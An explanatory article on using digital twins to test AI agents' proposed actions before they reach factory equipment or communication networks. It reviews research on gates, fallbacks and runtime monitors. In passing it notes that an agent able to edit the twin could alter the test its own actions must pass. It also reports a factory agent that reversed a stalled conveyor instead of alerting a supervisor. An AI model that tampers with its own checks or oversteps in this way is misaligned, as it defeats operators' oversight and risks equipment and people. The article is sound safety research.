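# Digital twins as a safety layer between AI agents, people and physical systems in factories and wireless networks

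## What a digital twin is and how it can stand between an agent and a physical system

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as a pump, a production line or a mobile phone network. Data from the system keeps the model up to date. Engineers use twins to predict how the system will behave, find faults and test changes before making them. Researchers have recently proposed also putting the twin between a physical system and an AI agent, which is software that chooses actions towards a goal. The agent could learn in the twin instead of on live equipment, and its decisions could be tested there before they are carried out. Operators could afterwards compare what the equipment does with what the twin predicted.

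The practice of twinning predates the term "digital twin". *Network Digital Twin (NDT)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to NASA's Apollo programme, whose engineers kept replica spacecraft on the ground to mirror the condition of the craft in flight. Michael Grieves presented the modern concept at the University of Michigan in 2002, according to the survey *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). For a long time, industrial twins covered the machinery but not the network connecting it. In *Impact of AI and Digital Twins on IIoT*, Han, Richerzhagen and colleagues (2022) expected this to change as factories came to rely on wireless links. In one of their examples, a factory plans the routes of its driverless carts together with the radio capacity the carts will need.

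### Twin, shadow and simulation

An engineer can use the manufacturer's data to simulate a pump that feeds liquid into a pressure vessel in a chemical plant. Given a motor speed, the equations produce a flow and a pressure that hold for any pump of that type in good condition. If the model is connected to one pump's sensors, software can compare the measured flow with the computed flow every few seconds and correct the model for wear and for dirt in the filter. The model is then a digital twin, which describes that particular pump in its current condition. Engineers call this correction synchronisation, and it brings the twin's state and parameters back into line with the physical system.

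The second example is a base station, the equipment that connects phones and other devices to a mobile network by radio. *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) uses a testbed of one base station and three devices: a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone that streams live video. A twin of that station would take in the demand and signal quality of those three devices, whereas a general simulator would draw the traffic and radio conditions from standard statistical models. The twin would be a network digital twin, meaning one whose physical counterpart is a communication network, with its devices, configuration, traffic and radio conditions.

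Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, according to how closely each is integrated with its physical object. The usual test is which way data flows without human help. With a digital model, people transfer the data by hand in both directions. With a digital shadow, sensor readings flow into the model automatically, but a person has to make any change to the object. For example, an engineer sees in the model that a pump could run 5% faster and types in the new speed. With a digital twin in the strict sense, software also sends the new speed to the pump automatically.

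By that test, Kritzinger and Karner found few publications about real twins and more about models and shadows. Researchers still use the term loosely. Zhou and colleagues treat two-way interaction as the main difference between a network twin and a simulator, but they add that some uses do not require this interaction in real time. They also say that a twin can work as an isolated simulation platform while engineers assess a configuration change.

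For safety, the wider definition of a digital twin is more useful than the strict one. Checking an agent's action depends on data flowing from the physical system to the model, since a model with stale data might test the action against a pump's past condition. The risk lies in the flow back to the system, because an automatic return path can carry a wrong forecast straight to the equipment, so a safety layer deliberately interrupts that path. In the wider sense, a digital twin is a model of a particular physical system, updated with data from it, that people or software use to predict or influence its behaviour.

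Several standards bodies have written their own definitions. ISO 23247, the series for factories, has six parts and covers topics from general principles to information exchange. The fifth part, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2026), appeared in June 2026 and deals with linking twins to data from the rest of a product's life cycle. ISO dates the sixth part, on building twins out of other twins, to July. The series is a framework, so users choose their own data formats and protocols.

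The International Telecommunication Union set out requirements and an architecture for digital twins of networks in its recommendation Y.3090 in 2022, and added a related recommendation, *Digital twin for management and orchestration in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* (2024). The document by Zhou and colleagues comes from the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the IETF, which writes the Internet's technical standards. Version 13, issued on 1 July 2026, is a work in progress and will not become an Internet Standard at any level. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, has come closer to something vendors can build to. Its specification TS 28.561 is part of Release 19, and the European institute ETSI published the current text in April 2026 as *5G; Management and orchestration; Management aspects of Network Digital Twins* (2026). A follow-up study for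 Release 20 was still a 3GPP draft in February.

In a proposed revision to its specification, 3GPP asks that operations on the replica give "a good approximation" to the same operations on the real network. How close the approximation must be depends on what the twin is used for, and a twin can follow the architecture in any of these documents and still predict badly.

### Two kinds of agent

This field has two kinds of agent, and Tao and colleagues describe both with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a state $s$, such as the load on the base station and the demand of each device, and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $\tilde{s}$ with probability $P(\tilde{s} \mid s, a)$ and returns a reward $R(s, a)$, such as the total throughput. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To the agent, a twin is a second process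 of the same form, with its own $P$ and $R$ in place of the real ones.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, and training adjusts its policy towards those that earned more reward. Its states and actions are lists of numbers in a format the designer fixed beforehand. In Tao and colleagues' testbed, the agent divides resource blocks, which are small portions of the radio spectrum, among a smartphone, a laptop and a camera. One action might give them 50%, 30% and 20% of the blocks, respectively.

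A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model, and its state is text. In AgentRAN, which Tao and colleagues cite, the prompt holds the agent's role, recent performance figures and the history of its decisions. The action is the control decision the model then writes, which at the chemical plant might be a command to raise the pump's target flow from 40 to 45 cubic metres an hour. Such agents can also plan and use outside tools, and Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, point out that this makes it hard to guarantee that their decisions stay within the expected limits.

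This difference affects how engineers can check the agent. With the first kind, they know the whole range of possible actions before the agent runs and can sample it, but a language model can propose an action that nobody listed. Software must also turn the model's text into definite settings before a twin can run it. If that translation is wrong, the twin tests a different action from the one that reaches the pump.

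### Where the action enters

Neither agent normally acts on equipment directly. In a process plant, the lowest layer consists of controllers, small dedicated computers that read a sensor and adjust a valve or motor many times a second. Given a target of 40 cubic metres an hour, the controller speeds up or slows down the pump to hold that flow. Operators use supervisory software, the layer above the controllers, to monitor the plant and change the targets, typically at intervals of minutes or longer. The emergency shutdown system is separate from both layers, with its own sensors and logic. It stops the pump when the pressure passes a fixed limit, regardless of commands from the other layers.

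An agent that changes target flows works at the supervisory level. Its mistakes still pass through an ordinary controller, with the shutdown system as a backup. A twin adds a check before the agent's changes reach the controller. It can't replace the shutdown system, which is valuable because it works even when every model of the plant is wrong.

The mobile-network counterpart is O-RAN, an open architecture for radio networks in which separate control applications, often from different suppliers, can adjust the network. Its near-real-time controller runs applications called xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Its non-real-time controller works on timescales above 1 second, handles longer-term optimisation and policies, and maintains the AI models. The base station's own scheduler is faster than either. Both controllers are designed to tune the network, not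 to shut it down in an emergency. Belter and Głąbowski report that existing safeguards against conflicting xApps mostly follow fixed rules and may undo a configuration only after performance has dropped.

These timescales limit what a twin can do. A simulation that takes 20 seconds, for example, can test a new policy before the non-real-time controller issues it. But it is too slow to test each action of an xApp, because even the slowest loop at that level has only one second in total. The engineer must then either use a faster, cruder model or test the xApp's policy in advance and let individual actions through unchecked. Belter and Głąbowski treat the trade-off between a check's depth and its delay as an open research problem.

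### Three jobs for the twin

The first use of a twin is to train the agent. An agent that learns by trial and error on a live network will interrupt customers' service. Zhou and colleagues contrast the slow learning of such algorithms with the 99.999% reliability that operators must deliver, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. In a twin, the agent can give the surveillance camera too little capacity ten thousand times without interrupting any real video. But the agent learns to suit the twin, which may behave differently from the real network. Tao and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in a twin with smooth, steady traffic. It learns a rigid way of sharing out capacity, which may fail when real traffic comes in bursts. The value of the training therefore depends heavily on fidelity, meaning how closely the twin behaves like the physical system for a stated purpose.

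The twin can also test an action before it takes effect, as part of a pre-action check. Software copies the present state of the system into the twin, applies the proposed action, runs the model forward and reads off the result, such as the pressure in the vessel over the next ten minutes or the camera's data rate. ETSI lists evaluating high-risk network operations, verifying configurations and generating training data among the use cases in the 3GPP specification.

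Monitoring comes after the action. The twin receives the same commands as the pump, and software compares the predicted pressure with the measured one. A growing gap is a warning, but it doesn't by itself show whether the pump has developed a fault, the action had an effect that the model leaves out, or the pump is healthy and the twin no longer matches it.

A twin can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. For training, it has to run fast and be accurate across a wide range of conditions, including many that the plant seldom meets, but it matters little if its information about the filter is a day old. For a pre-action check, the twin only has to be accurate near the plant's present state, but day-old information about the filter could make the check wrong.

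It also matters who controls the twin. A 2025 draft contribution to 3GPP lets the implementer decide whether the twin sits inside or outside the software that automates the network. Su and colleagues describe four stages of development, in the last of which language models and agents manage the twin autonomously. This may be convenient for optimisation, but it makes the twin a weaker safety measure, because an agent that can alter the twin can also alter the test that its own actions have to pass.

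### Prediction and permission

Suppose the twin works well and predicts that the higher target flow will bring the vessel to 8.6 bar. Belter and Głąbowski argue that whether the command should go through is a separate question. The twin estimates what is likely to happen if the action goes ahead, but that estimate alone doesn't determine whether the action is allowed under current conditions.

The pump example shows why. Permission depends on the vessel's pressure limit, how much margin the plant's owner wants below it, whether a maintenance crew has closed off a relief valve, and whether another controller is about to heat the vessel. Belter and Głąbowski give a general list of a decision's assumptions that somebody has to keep checking: the network is in the expected state with the expected resources free, the input data is valid, no other controller is acting against the decision, policies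 and service requirements allow it, and the dependencies between components are stable. They illustrate the third assumption with two controllers on one network, where one switches resources off to save energy while the other adds resources for an expected increase in traffic. Service can get worse even though each controller acts correctly for its own objective.

A richer twin that included the relief valve and the second controller could predict some of these unknowns. But no model, however rich, contains the limit itself. People have to decide and write down how close to 9 bar a plant may run, or how far the camera's picture may degrade so that the laptop's game runs smoothly. The architecture of Zhou and colleagues counts "logic", which includes control and optimisation, among the five elements of a network twin, so a single piece of software may well do both the predicting and the permitting.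 These are still two functions, and each can fail while the other works.

The gate is the component that allows or refuses a proposed action based on the result of a check. It can make a false pass, which allows an unsafe action, or a false refusal, which blocks a safe one. A careless limit can cause a false pass even when the forecast is accurate, as can a twin that puts the pressure half a bar too low when the limit itself is careful. Too many false refusals defeat the purpose of having the agent and tempt operators to bypass the gate. The plant also needs a fallback, a simple and conservative behaviour that takes over when a refusal leaves it with no approved action. For the pump, this could be holding the last approved flow.

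Belter and Głąbowski draw on runtime assurance for the permitting side, which means monitoring a system in operation and handing control to a safer controller when the system's limits come under threat. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Their paper is a review with an initial architecture and a formal model, and it leaves experimental evaluation for later work, so it supports the distinction between predicting and permitting better than it supports any particular way of building the gate. A pre-action check relies on a forecast made before anything has moved, while a runtime monitor can use measurements from the real pump but starts later.

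## Testing an agent's proposed action in a twin of an industrial process

When a gate rejects an action and returns the reason, the agent can use that reason to propose a better one, and this loop repeats until an action passes or the attempts run out. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes such a loop for language-model agents in chemical plants, tested on abstract planning problems and a pair of small laboratory heaters.

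### The loop

The design has four agents and a simulation. A monitoring agent compares the plant's sensor readings with the bounds for its current operating state. Vyas and Mercangöz represent these states as a finite state machine, a list of the conditions a plant can be in and the permitted moves between them. The pump at the chemical plant might have the states "normal", "filter blocked", "running on the standby filter" and "stopped". If the filter blocks and the flow drops out of bounds, the monitoring agent calls the action agent.

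The action agent receives the plant's current and desired states and proposes a move. This can be a step in the state machine, such as switching to the standby filter, or a new setting, such as a higher target flow. Software applies the move to the twin and records how the simulated plant responds. A validation agent compares that record with the plant's limits and the permitted moves. If the pressure in the vessel would reach 9.3 bar against a limit of 9, the validation agent writes a rejection report identifying the limit exceeded. A reprompting agent uses the report to write a new prompt advising the action agent on what to change, and the action agent proposes another move.

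The designer fixes the number of rounds in advance. If no round yields a valid move, a safety override hands control of the plant to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator. Much of the design's safety depends on this override, because a language model is not guaranteed to find a valid move.

The success of a retry depends on the quality of the rejection report, because Vyas and Mercangöz run their language models with settings that make the output nearly repeatable. An unchanged prompt would tend to produce the same rejected move again.

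### Recovery paths through random state machines

In the first experiment, a language model had to find a path from a faulty state to the normal one. Vyas and Mercangöz generated random state machines with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 permitted moves between them, and gave the model each machine as a list of its permitted moves. The model proposed a path, and the simulation step followed it and reported any move that was not on the list. The model then had up to five further attempts.

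They tried GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and a small open Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of machines for which each model's first path was valid. For Llama, it also gives the share solved after the retries. Both OpenAI models reached 100% after the retries at every size.

| States | Permitted moves | GPT-4o, first try | GPT-4o-mini, first try | Llama, first try | Llama, after retries |
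|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 95% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 15 | 90% | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 15 | 105 | 90% | 80% | 25% | 45% |
| 25 | 300 | 80% | 85% | 25% | 30% |

There were 20 machines of each size, so the bottom row means that the same feedback loop corrected all four of GPT-4o's failures on the largest machines but only one of Llama's fifteen. Vyas and Mercangöz found that most reprompts led back to a path the models had already tried, even though the new prompts told them to avoid those paths. A rejection report is therefore useful only to a model that can act on it, and an engineer who switches to a smaller model, perhaps to keep plant data on site, can't assume that the loop will still converge.

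The abstract gives the number of machines as 180, but the method and results describe ten sizes with 20 machines each, or 200 in total. The range in the abstract covers all ten sizes, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy in the count. The average length of the shortest possible path also differs between models at four of the ten sizes, though it should depend only on the machines. The three models may therefore not have faced identical problems, but this could hardly explain a gap as wide as the one between 100% and 30%.

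The large machines are also easier than their size suggests. A machine with 25 states has 600 possible moves between different states, and the experiment permitted 300 of them, so the goal is one move away about half the time, and there is nearly always a route through a single other state. The hard part is reading a long list accurately. A standard search algorithm would solve all of these machines almost instantly, so the experiment is better evidence about whether feedback corrects a language model than about whether a plant needs a language model for this task.

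A path counted as valid if every move in it was on the list of permitted moves. That list fully defined the environment, and no physical model was used. In a plant, engineers would have to derive the list from the equipment, and a permitted move made at the wrong moment could still overheat a vessel.

The experiment also left out the safety override. After five failed retries, the software kept the last path. For Llama on the largest machines, 14 of 20 runs ended with a path that the check had just rejected. This is harmless in a benchmark, but in a plant the same code would treat a rejected path as approved whenever the retries ran out.

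### Two heaters and a fan

Vyas and Mercangöz ran the second experiment on real hardware. They took two Temperature Control Lab kits, which are small heater boards made for teaching, and pointed a fan at one of them to imitate a fault. The agent had to hold the average temperature of the two heaters at a target by setting each heater's power between 0 and 0.3 watts. For comparison, they also ran a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which computes its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

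The researchers measured the time-weighted mean absolute error, which is how far the temperature was from the target on average over the run. On the hardware, the error was 0.76 for the PID controller and 1.03 for GPT-3.5, about a third higher. Starting conditions and room temperature varied from run to run, which made the hardware hard to work with, so the researchers wrote a twin of the heaters in Python and used it for most of the tests. On the twin, the error was 0.21 for the PID controller and 0.62 for GPT-3.5, about three times as large. GPT-4o had an error of 0.82, worse than the older GPT-3.5, and two Llama models had errors of about 2.

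The abstract says the language model and the PID controller performed similarly, which fits the hardware result better than the twin result. The PID figures also give some indication of how well the twin matched the heaters, since the same type of controller had an error 3.6 times as large on the hardware as on the twin. Different starting conditions may explain some of this gap, but an engineer who had only the twin's figure would have expected much tighter control than the real heaters gave.

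The language model also took longer to settle on an action with the hardware, averaging 34 seconds compared with 12 seconds with the twin. The twin stood still while the model worked, but the real heaters kept changing. The new readings conflicted with the expected ones, which led to more retries. Each command was meant to run for 30 seconds, so the average decision on the hardware took longer than the period it covered.

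The most useful result for the design of a check concerns forecasting. The researchers compared the language model's own temperature forecasts with the solution of the heater's energy equation:

$$m c_p \frac{dT}{dt} = Q - UA\,(T - T_a) - \varepsilon \sigma A\,(T^4 - T_a^4)$$

The left side is the heat that the heater stores as its temperature $T$ changes, where $m$ is its mass and $c_p$ its heat capacity. The first term on the right, $Q$, is the electrical power. The second term is the heat lost to the surrounding air at temperature $T_a$, where $A$ is the surface area and $U$ the rate of heat transfer. The last term is the heat lost by radiation, which depends on the emissivity $\varepsilon$ and a physical constant $\sigma$.

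The language model's forecast was 0.09 kelvin too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 kelvin too high after 30. Between those two times, the temperature rose by about half a kelvin according to the equation, while the model predicted a rise of 3.7. Its forecast climbs in an almost straight line, as if the heater lost no heat, and in one of the paper's worked examples the model does leave out the losses. It multiplies 0.291 watts by 30 seconds to get 8.73 joules and sets this equal to $m c_p \Delta T$. With the constants in the prompt, 2 joules warm the heater by 1 kelvin, so the predicted rise is 4.4 kelvin. But a heater at about 306 kelvin in a room at 293 loses roughly 0.23 watts, and the remaining 0.06 watts would warm it by less than 1 kelvin in 30 seconds.

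This is a strong argument for an independent simulator, because an agent that judges its own proposal by its own forecast carries the same mistake into the proposal and the test. However, the comparison used the solution of the twin's equation as its reference, not temperature measurements, so it shows how badly the language model solved the equation but not how well the equation describes the heater.

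The experiment only partly followed this advice. The twin mostly replaced the plant that the agent was controlling. The published prompts assign another language-model agent to calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead after a rejection, and a further agent to pass on a validation tool's verdict as a single "true" or "false". Ordinary software could return that verdict directly, and using a language model adds only a chance of error.

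The limits need as much scrutiny as the forecast. The paper describes checks on whether the average temperature would move closer to the target and whether the power was within range. Neither limits the temperature of an individual heater, so the average could meet a 40-degree target with one heater at 60 degrees and the other, under the fan, at 20. In another worked example, the model splits the power equally between the heaters regardless of their temperatures, and the hotter one overheats. The range check on power was cruder but useful, and a fixed limit like this doesn't require a twin. GPT-3.5's commands triggered 20 retries for breaking the power limit on the hardware and none on the twin.

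As in the first experiment, the software had no fallback. After a set number of rounds, it applied the best action it had found. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest using such agents first as advisers to operators, and conclude that PID remains the better choice where delay matters.

Newer models have since superseded all the language models in the two experiments, so the success rates and forecast errors are weak evidence of how current models would perform. A newer model may well account for heat losses, but it would still need a check that doesn't depend on it doing so, and the handover to a fallback would still need a test.

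### Returning a failed plan as a constraint

A rejection can also be made binding on the proposer. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a system that decides which data centre runs each AI workload and how traffic travels between the sites. The operator writes the limits on power, carbon, water and network delay as inequalities. The proposer, a mathematical optimiser, then searches for the plan with the lowest environmental impact among those that meet them all.

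These inequalities simplify the physical system, so a twin tests each plan before it is carried out. It checks whether the cooling can carry the new load in the present weather, whether the transformers and backup supplies can handle the power fluctuations, whether the traffic would overload shared links, and whether the plan obeys rules about where data may go. If a plan fails, the optimiser receives a new constraint that excludes it and solves the problem again.

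Suppose the twin predicts that the third site would overheat if jobs A and B both ran there. With $x_{3A} = 1$ meaning that job A runs at site 3, the new constraint could be

$$x_{3A} + x_{3B} \le 1$$

The optimiser can still send either job to that site, but it is mathematically impossible for it to send both again. Llama, by contrast, could propose a path again even after receiving feedback that it was invalid. The optimiser can also prove that no plan satisfies all the limits and identify a small set of limits that conflict. When a language model fails five times, the operator still doesn't know whether a valid plan exists.

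The inequality that the software derives from a simulated failure should exclude plans that would fail for the same reason, without excluding safe ones. With 8 sites and 20 workloads, there are about $10^{18}$ ways to assign the workloads, so if each constraint rules out only the exact plan that failed, the optimiser can return a nearly identical plan that fails for the same reason. A constraint that is too broad, such as one that closes site 3 altogether, causes false refusals. In the example above, a person or program had to work out that the combination of A and B caused the overheating, and a twin that reports only a temperature doesn't identify that cause.

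Cruzes sets a time limit on the loop. If time runs out, the workloads stay where they are and the operator gets an alert. This is a sensible fallback for a data centre, provided the current arrangement is still safe. It might not be sensible for the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz have in mind, because their loop starts after something has gone wrong, and keeping the current state could prolong the fault.

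The design also covers missing data. If the reading for available power is too old, the software substitutes a cautious value, such as the lowest of the past hour. If a network link's fault status is unknown, the software stops optimising until fresh data arrives. Using the last known value instead could lead the software to approve a plan that relies on capacity that no longer exists.

The evidence for this design is limited. In solver tests with 8 sites and 20 workloads, the median time was 0.12 seconds and the slowest of five cases took 60 seconds, within a control cycle of five minutes. These times cover only the optimiser. Five attempts at 60 seconds each would fill the cycle and leave no time for the twin to run. The rest of the evaluation is a qualitative comparison of three scenarios, which Cruzes asks readers to treat as an indication of direction only. The results include no figures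 on how often the twin rejected a plan or whether it was right to do so.

### Factory agents that act without a simulated test

Some language-model agents in factories have a twin but don't use it to test their actions first. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, brings together five papers on such systems. The twin in these systems is mainly an interface that describes the state of the production line in text the agent can read and offers functions the agent can call, such as starting a conveyor. The results indicate roughly how many errors a pre-action check would have to catch.

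In the first paper, from 2023, agents planned production steps for 50 tasks that users described in ordinary language. On a modular production system in the laboratory, 88% of the planned sequences ran successfully and achieved their purpose. Elsewhere the dissertation gives 88% as the share of operations that succeeded, which would be a weaker result because one failed operation can make a whole sequence fail.

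A later experiment used 100 test cases. In each, the agent read a series of events from the line and issued one command, which Xia compared with a reference command. GPT-4o, also a superseded model, was right in 81% of cases. It made no mistakes in routine operation, but it was right only 41% of the time in exceptional situations, such as a missing part or a failed sensor, where a safety layer matters most.

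One wrong command came after a conveyor failed to move forward. The agent should have alerted the supervisor, but instead ordered the conveyor to run in reverse for two seconds, explaining that this might clear a jam. The command was well formed and the line could have carried it out, so a twin would probably have passed it unless the twin included jammed workpieces or somebody had written a rule that a stalled conveyor needs human attention.

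Xia greatly improved the models' accuracy by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of events paired with correct commands. GPT-4o then got all 100 cases right, and three of the four open models reached 95% to 97%. The fourth, a Mistral model, improved from 29% to 45% overall but fell from 19% to 9% on exceptions. Because average accuracy can rise while the dangerous cases get worse, an engineer who fine-tunes an agent should check the exceptions separately.

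The perfect score does not show that the model can handle unfamiliar situations, because a fine-tuned model does well on situations that resemble its training examples. Xia recommends fine-tuning only where engineers can characterise the range of inputs in advance, but the faults that worry a plant operator most are often ones nobody anticipated. People supervised the laboratory systems throughout, and the dissertation leaves automatic verification of the agent's commands, through simulation and formal checks, to future work.

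One of the five papers comes closer to a simulated test. Its agents control a simulation of containers being mixed, reading a snapshot of the state after each step and then choosing the next command. An agent can explore a strategy this way without touching equipment, but the system has no check that decides whether a command may be sent to a real plant.

### A full check on simulated sorting lines

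Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built a system that tests each proposal before a person decides on it. They applied it to a hospital department that sorts sterilised surgical instruments into sets. The department's four lines, each with a robot arm, exist only in a physics simulator.

An operator types a request, such as higher output for line 1. A language model running on a local server turns it into structured data, and the software generates three candidate strategies. It runs each one in the simulator, discards any that break a mandatory limit, and ranks the rest by how well they meet the throughput target. The operator sees the best one with its evidence and can accept it, revise the request or cancel. If no candidate survives, the system reports why and prompts the operator to revise the request, whereas the loop of Vyas and Mercangöz keeps trying on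 its own.

The simulation caught errors that earlier checks could not. The language model correctly translated a request for at least 120 instruments an hour on every line, but all three candidates fell short in the simulator, so the system recommended none. The system also blocked a request to make knife handles the target of line 2, because the candidates failed to meet an existing throughput limit. In two other cases the simulation evidence was incomplete and the system withheld a recommendation, which is the right default for a gate because missing evidence of danger is a poor reason to approve an action.

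Overall, 18 of 28 test cases succeeded, counting correct refusals as successes. Of ten requests for a change of strategy, three went through all the applicable steps without manual correction. The system stopped seven of eight deliberately invalid inputs. The eighth, which set a target for a nonexistent line −2, passed candidate validation and stopped only when the test script cancelled it.

Most of the errors occurred before the simulator started. Ko and Lin checked 12 structured outputs for format and all were well formed, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed. In a side test, three open models each processed one request three times. All nine outputs had a valid structure, but only two preserved the operator's meaning. Gemma, the model used in the main system, applied a target for one line to all four lines in all three runs.

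The clearest case was a request to give priority to instruments other than scissors, which the language model turned into "first come, first served". The simulator ran that rule and correctly reported no deviation from it. The strategy failed only because its throughput was too low. On a faster line, the operator would have seen a recommendation, supported by the simulation, for a rule nobody had asked for. Because a better physics model wouldn't catch this mistake, the software has to compare the specification with the original request before the simulation runs, or show the operator in plain words which rule it is about to test.

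Successes were difficult to count. An automatic script passed 18 of the cases, but the researchers reviewed the records and overturned four of those passes, including the one for line −2, which the script had counted as a correct stop. The script had also marked three correct responses as failures. Published success rates for gates of this kind therefore depend on who did the scoring, and here the researchers both played the operators and judged the outcomes.

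A simulation took 164 seconds on average, and the whole process, from request to final record, took about ten minutes. That is fast enough for planning the next shift but much too slow for a fault that develops in seconds. The wrongly translated priority request took about as long to simulate as the successful ones, which is another reason to check that a translation preserves the request's meaning before simulating it.

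Ko and Lin did not compare the simulator with physical equipment, and they say they can't yet tell how often a strategy that works in the simulator would fail on a real line. In their best example, the request was for at least 90 instruments an hour on line 1, and the simulator predicted 91.6. The strategy passed by less than 2%, so the approval would be wrong if the simulated robot arm were just 2% too fast.

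## Testing configuration changes in a twin of a communication network

The behaviour of a communication network depends largely on the configuration files of its routers, the devices that pass data packets from one link to the next. Each file can run to a thousand lines or more. Routers also send each other messages about the addresses they can reach. Each router uses these messages and its own file to compute a forwarding table, which determines where it sends a packet next. A wrong line in one router's file can therefore cut off customers at the other end of the network.

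To test a configuration change, a twin has to predict the forwarding tables that the new configuration files would produce, and then the effect on traffic. No single tool does this accurately for a large network, so a network twin may combine formal models, emulation and traffic simulation.

### What each kind of tool catches

A formal model is a program that reproduces the rules by which routers compute their tables. Batfish, a widely used open-source example, reads the configuration files, computes the tables and checks them for every possible packet. An engineer can use it to check whether any packet could get from the public internet to a payroll server, a possibility that test packets alone cannot rule out. According to the Batfish paper *Validating the validator* (2020), the errors the tool looks for cause 50–80% of outages. Some research tools also cover every combination of link failures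 by turning the whole network into one logical formula.

Formal models can fall out of date because people write them by hand, while router makers keep changing their software. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Batfish could not process any of 1,500 configuration files from a large production network because they used features that its model lacked.

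In a smaller test with three routers in a row, Batfish predicted that the middle router could not reach the first. The manufacturer's software, given the same files, connected all three. Batfish had skipped a line that assigned an address because it came before the line that prepared the port for routing, an order that the manufacturer's software accepts. A gate that relied on this model would have rejected a working configuration, and the opposite mismatch would let a faulty one through.

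Emulation avoids this problem by running the manufacturer's router software on ordinary servers. Engineers load the configuration files, wait for the forwarding tables to settle, then read them. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator that ByteDance had used for three and a half years. Changes had caused about a third of the company's network incidents, a lower share than Batfish's developers give for outages in general, and 30% of those incidents involved behaviour specific to one manufacturer.

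In one incident, an operator switched off a router's connections to a group of neighbours and later switched them on again. On this make of router, switching off the group deleted the configuration lines that assigned the neighbours to it, and switching the group back on did not restore them. As a result, one link lost a setting that had made its route look longer, so all the traffic moved to that link and congested it. A model would include this behaviour only if its developers already knew about it, but the emulated router would behave the same way as the real one.

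Emulation would show the changed routes in that incident but not the congestion, because it doesn't carry the real traffic load. Gao and colleagues list congestion, delay and hardware failures among the problems their emulator misses. Emulation can also miss the effects of timing. Some routers choose between routes according to which message arrived first, and one run of the emulator shows only one of the possible outcomes.

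Traffic simulation takes the paths from another tool, adds an estimate of demand, and computes delays and lost packets. It can catch a change that leaves every address reachable but moves so much traffic onto one link that delays exceed what the operator promised. It can't find an error in a configuration file, and if the other tool supplies the wrong paths, the simulated delays are wrong too.

### Why fidelity costs scale

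Emulation takes a lot of memory and processing power because every emulated router runs a complete operating system. In tests by Krentsel and colleagues, each router needed about 1 GB of memory and half a processor, so a large server could hold 60 of them. A copy of a 30-router section of a production network took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about 3 more to settle. Some software that ByteDance uses needs 16 GB per device. The company therefore emulates less than 2% of its network. This includes all the core devices, where over 90% of its change-related incidents had occurred, and a sample of the rest.

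The cost grows much faster when engineers want to know whether a change is safe after links fail, because each combination of failures needs its own run. With $L$ links, of which $k$ fail, the number of combinations is

$$\binom{L}{k} = \frac{L!}{k!\,(L-k)!}$$

A network with 100 links has 4,950 possible pairs of failed links and 161,700 triples. At 3 minutes per run, one emulator would take about ten days to test the pairs and eleven months to test the triples. A formal model can check them all in one query, if it represents the routers correctly.

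*REAL* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut the memory needed for emulation by a factor of 8.3 and ran 4,500 unmodified routers on four ordinary servers. This makes larger copies practical, but the number of failure combinations still grows with the size of the network.

Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, use accurate but narrow tools to correct a formal model. They take one configuration and one concrete environment $e$, meaning a given set of failed links and outside routes. A trusted reference, such as an emulator, computes the actual routes $r$, and a solver compares them with the model's routes $r^{\#}$ using two formulas:

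$$e \wedge \bigwedge_{r}\,(r = r^{\#}) \qquad \text{must have a solution}$$

$$e \wedge \bigvee_{r}\,(r \neq r^{\#}) \qquad \text{must have no solution}$$

Together, the two checks test whether the model allows the actual routes and no others. When either check fails, an AI coding agent edits the model, and the software reruns all the tests. Another agent reads the revised model and writes new test cases to try to make it fail.

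The agents added three routing features to an existing model for between $19 and $42 per run. For one feature, they first ranked routes in the order given by the published standard, but failed tests led them to the different order used by the reference. However, the reference for two of the three features was Batfish, which is a handwritten model, so only one feature was tested against real router software. In most runs, the new test cases exposed errors after the model had passed all the original ones. The loop ends when the test-writing agent has no more tests to propose, and Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how many errors remain.

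### One change through Aether

Language models can decide which tests a configuration change needs. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom in which five language-model agents plan and run the tests. A person or other software writes the change and the agents check it, unlike in the propose-and-test loops for industrial plants, where an agent proposed the change.

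One test case comes from a past incident at a large internet provider. A router can announce a single summary entry for a range of addresses. The provider's engineers moved one of these summaries to a new router, which announced the range but had no routes to the addresses in it. The core routers split traffic evenly between the old and new routers, so half of the connections failed.

In Aether, such a change starts as a description in a ticket. The engineer talks to the assistant agent, which collects the ticket and passes work to the other agents. The agents use a map of the network, stored in a graph database and refreshed periodically with data from the live routers. The query agent translates plain-language questions, such as "Which routers announce this range?", into database queries.

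The impact agent then lists the devices that the change could affect and the risk of downtime. The planning agent writes the tests. For the summary route, the provider's experts wanted to confirm that the new router announced the summary, that the individual routes behind it were no longer visible elsewhere, and that unrelated traffic flowed as before. A basic connectivity test would have passed about half the time, because half the connections still worked.

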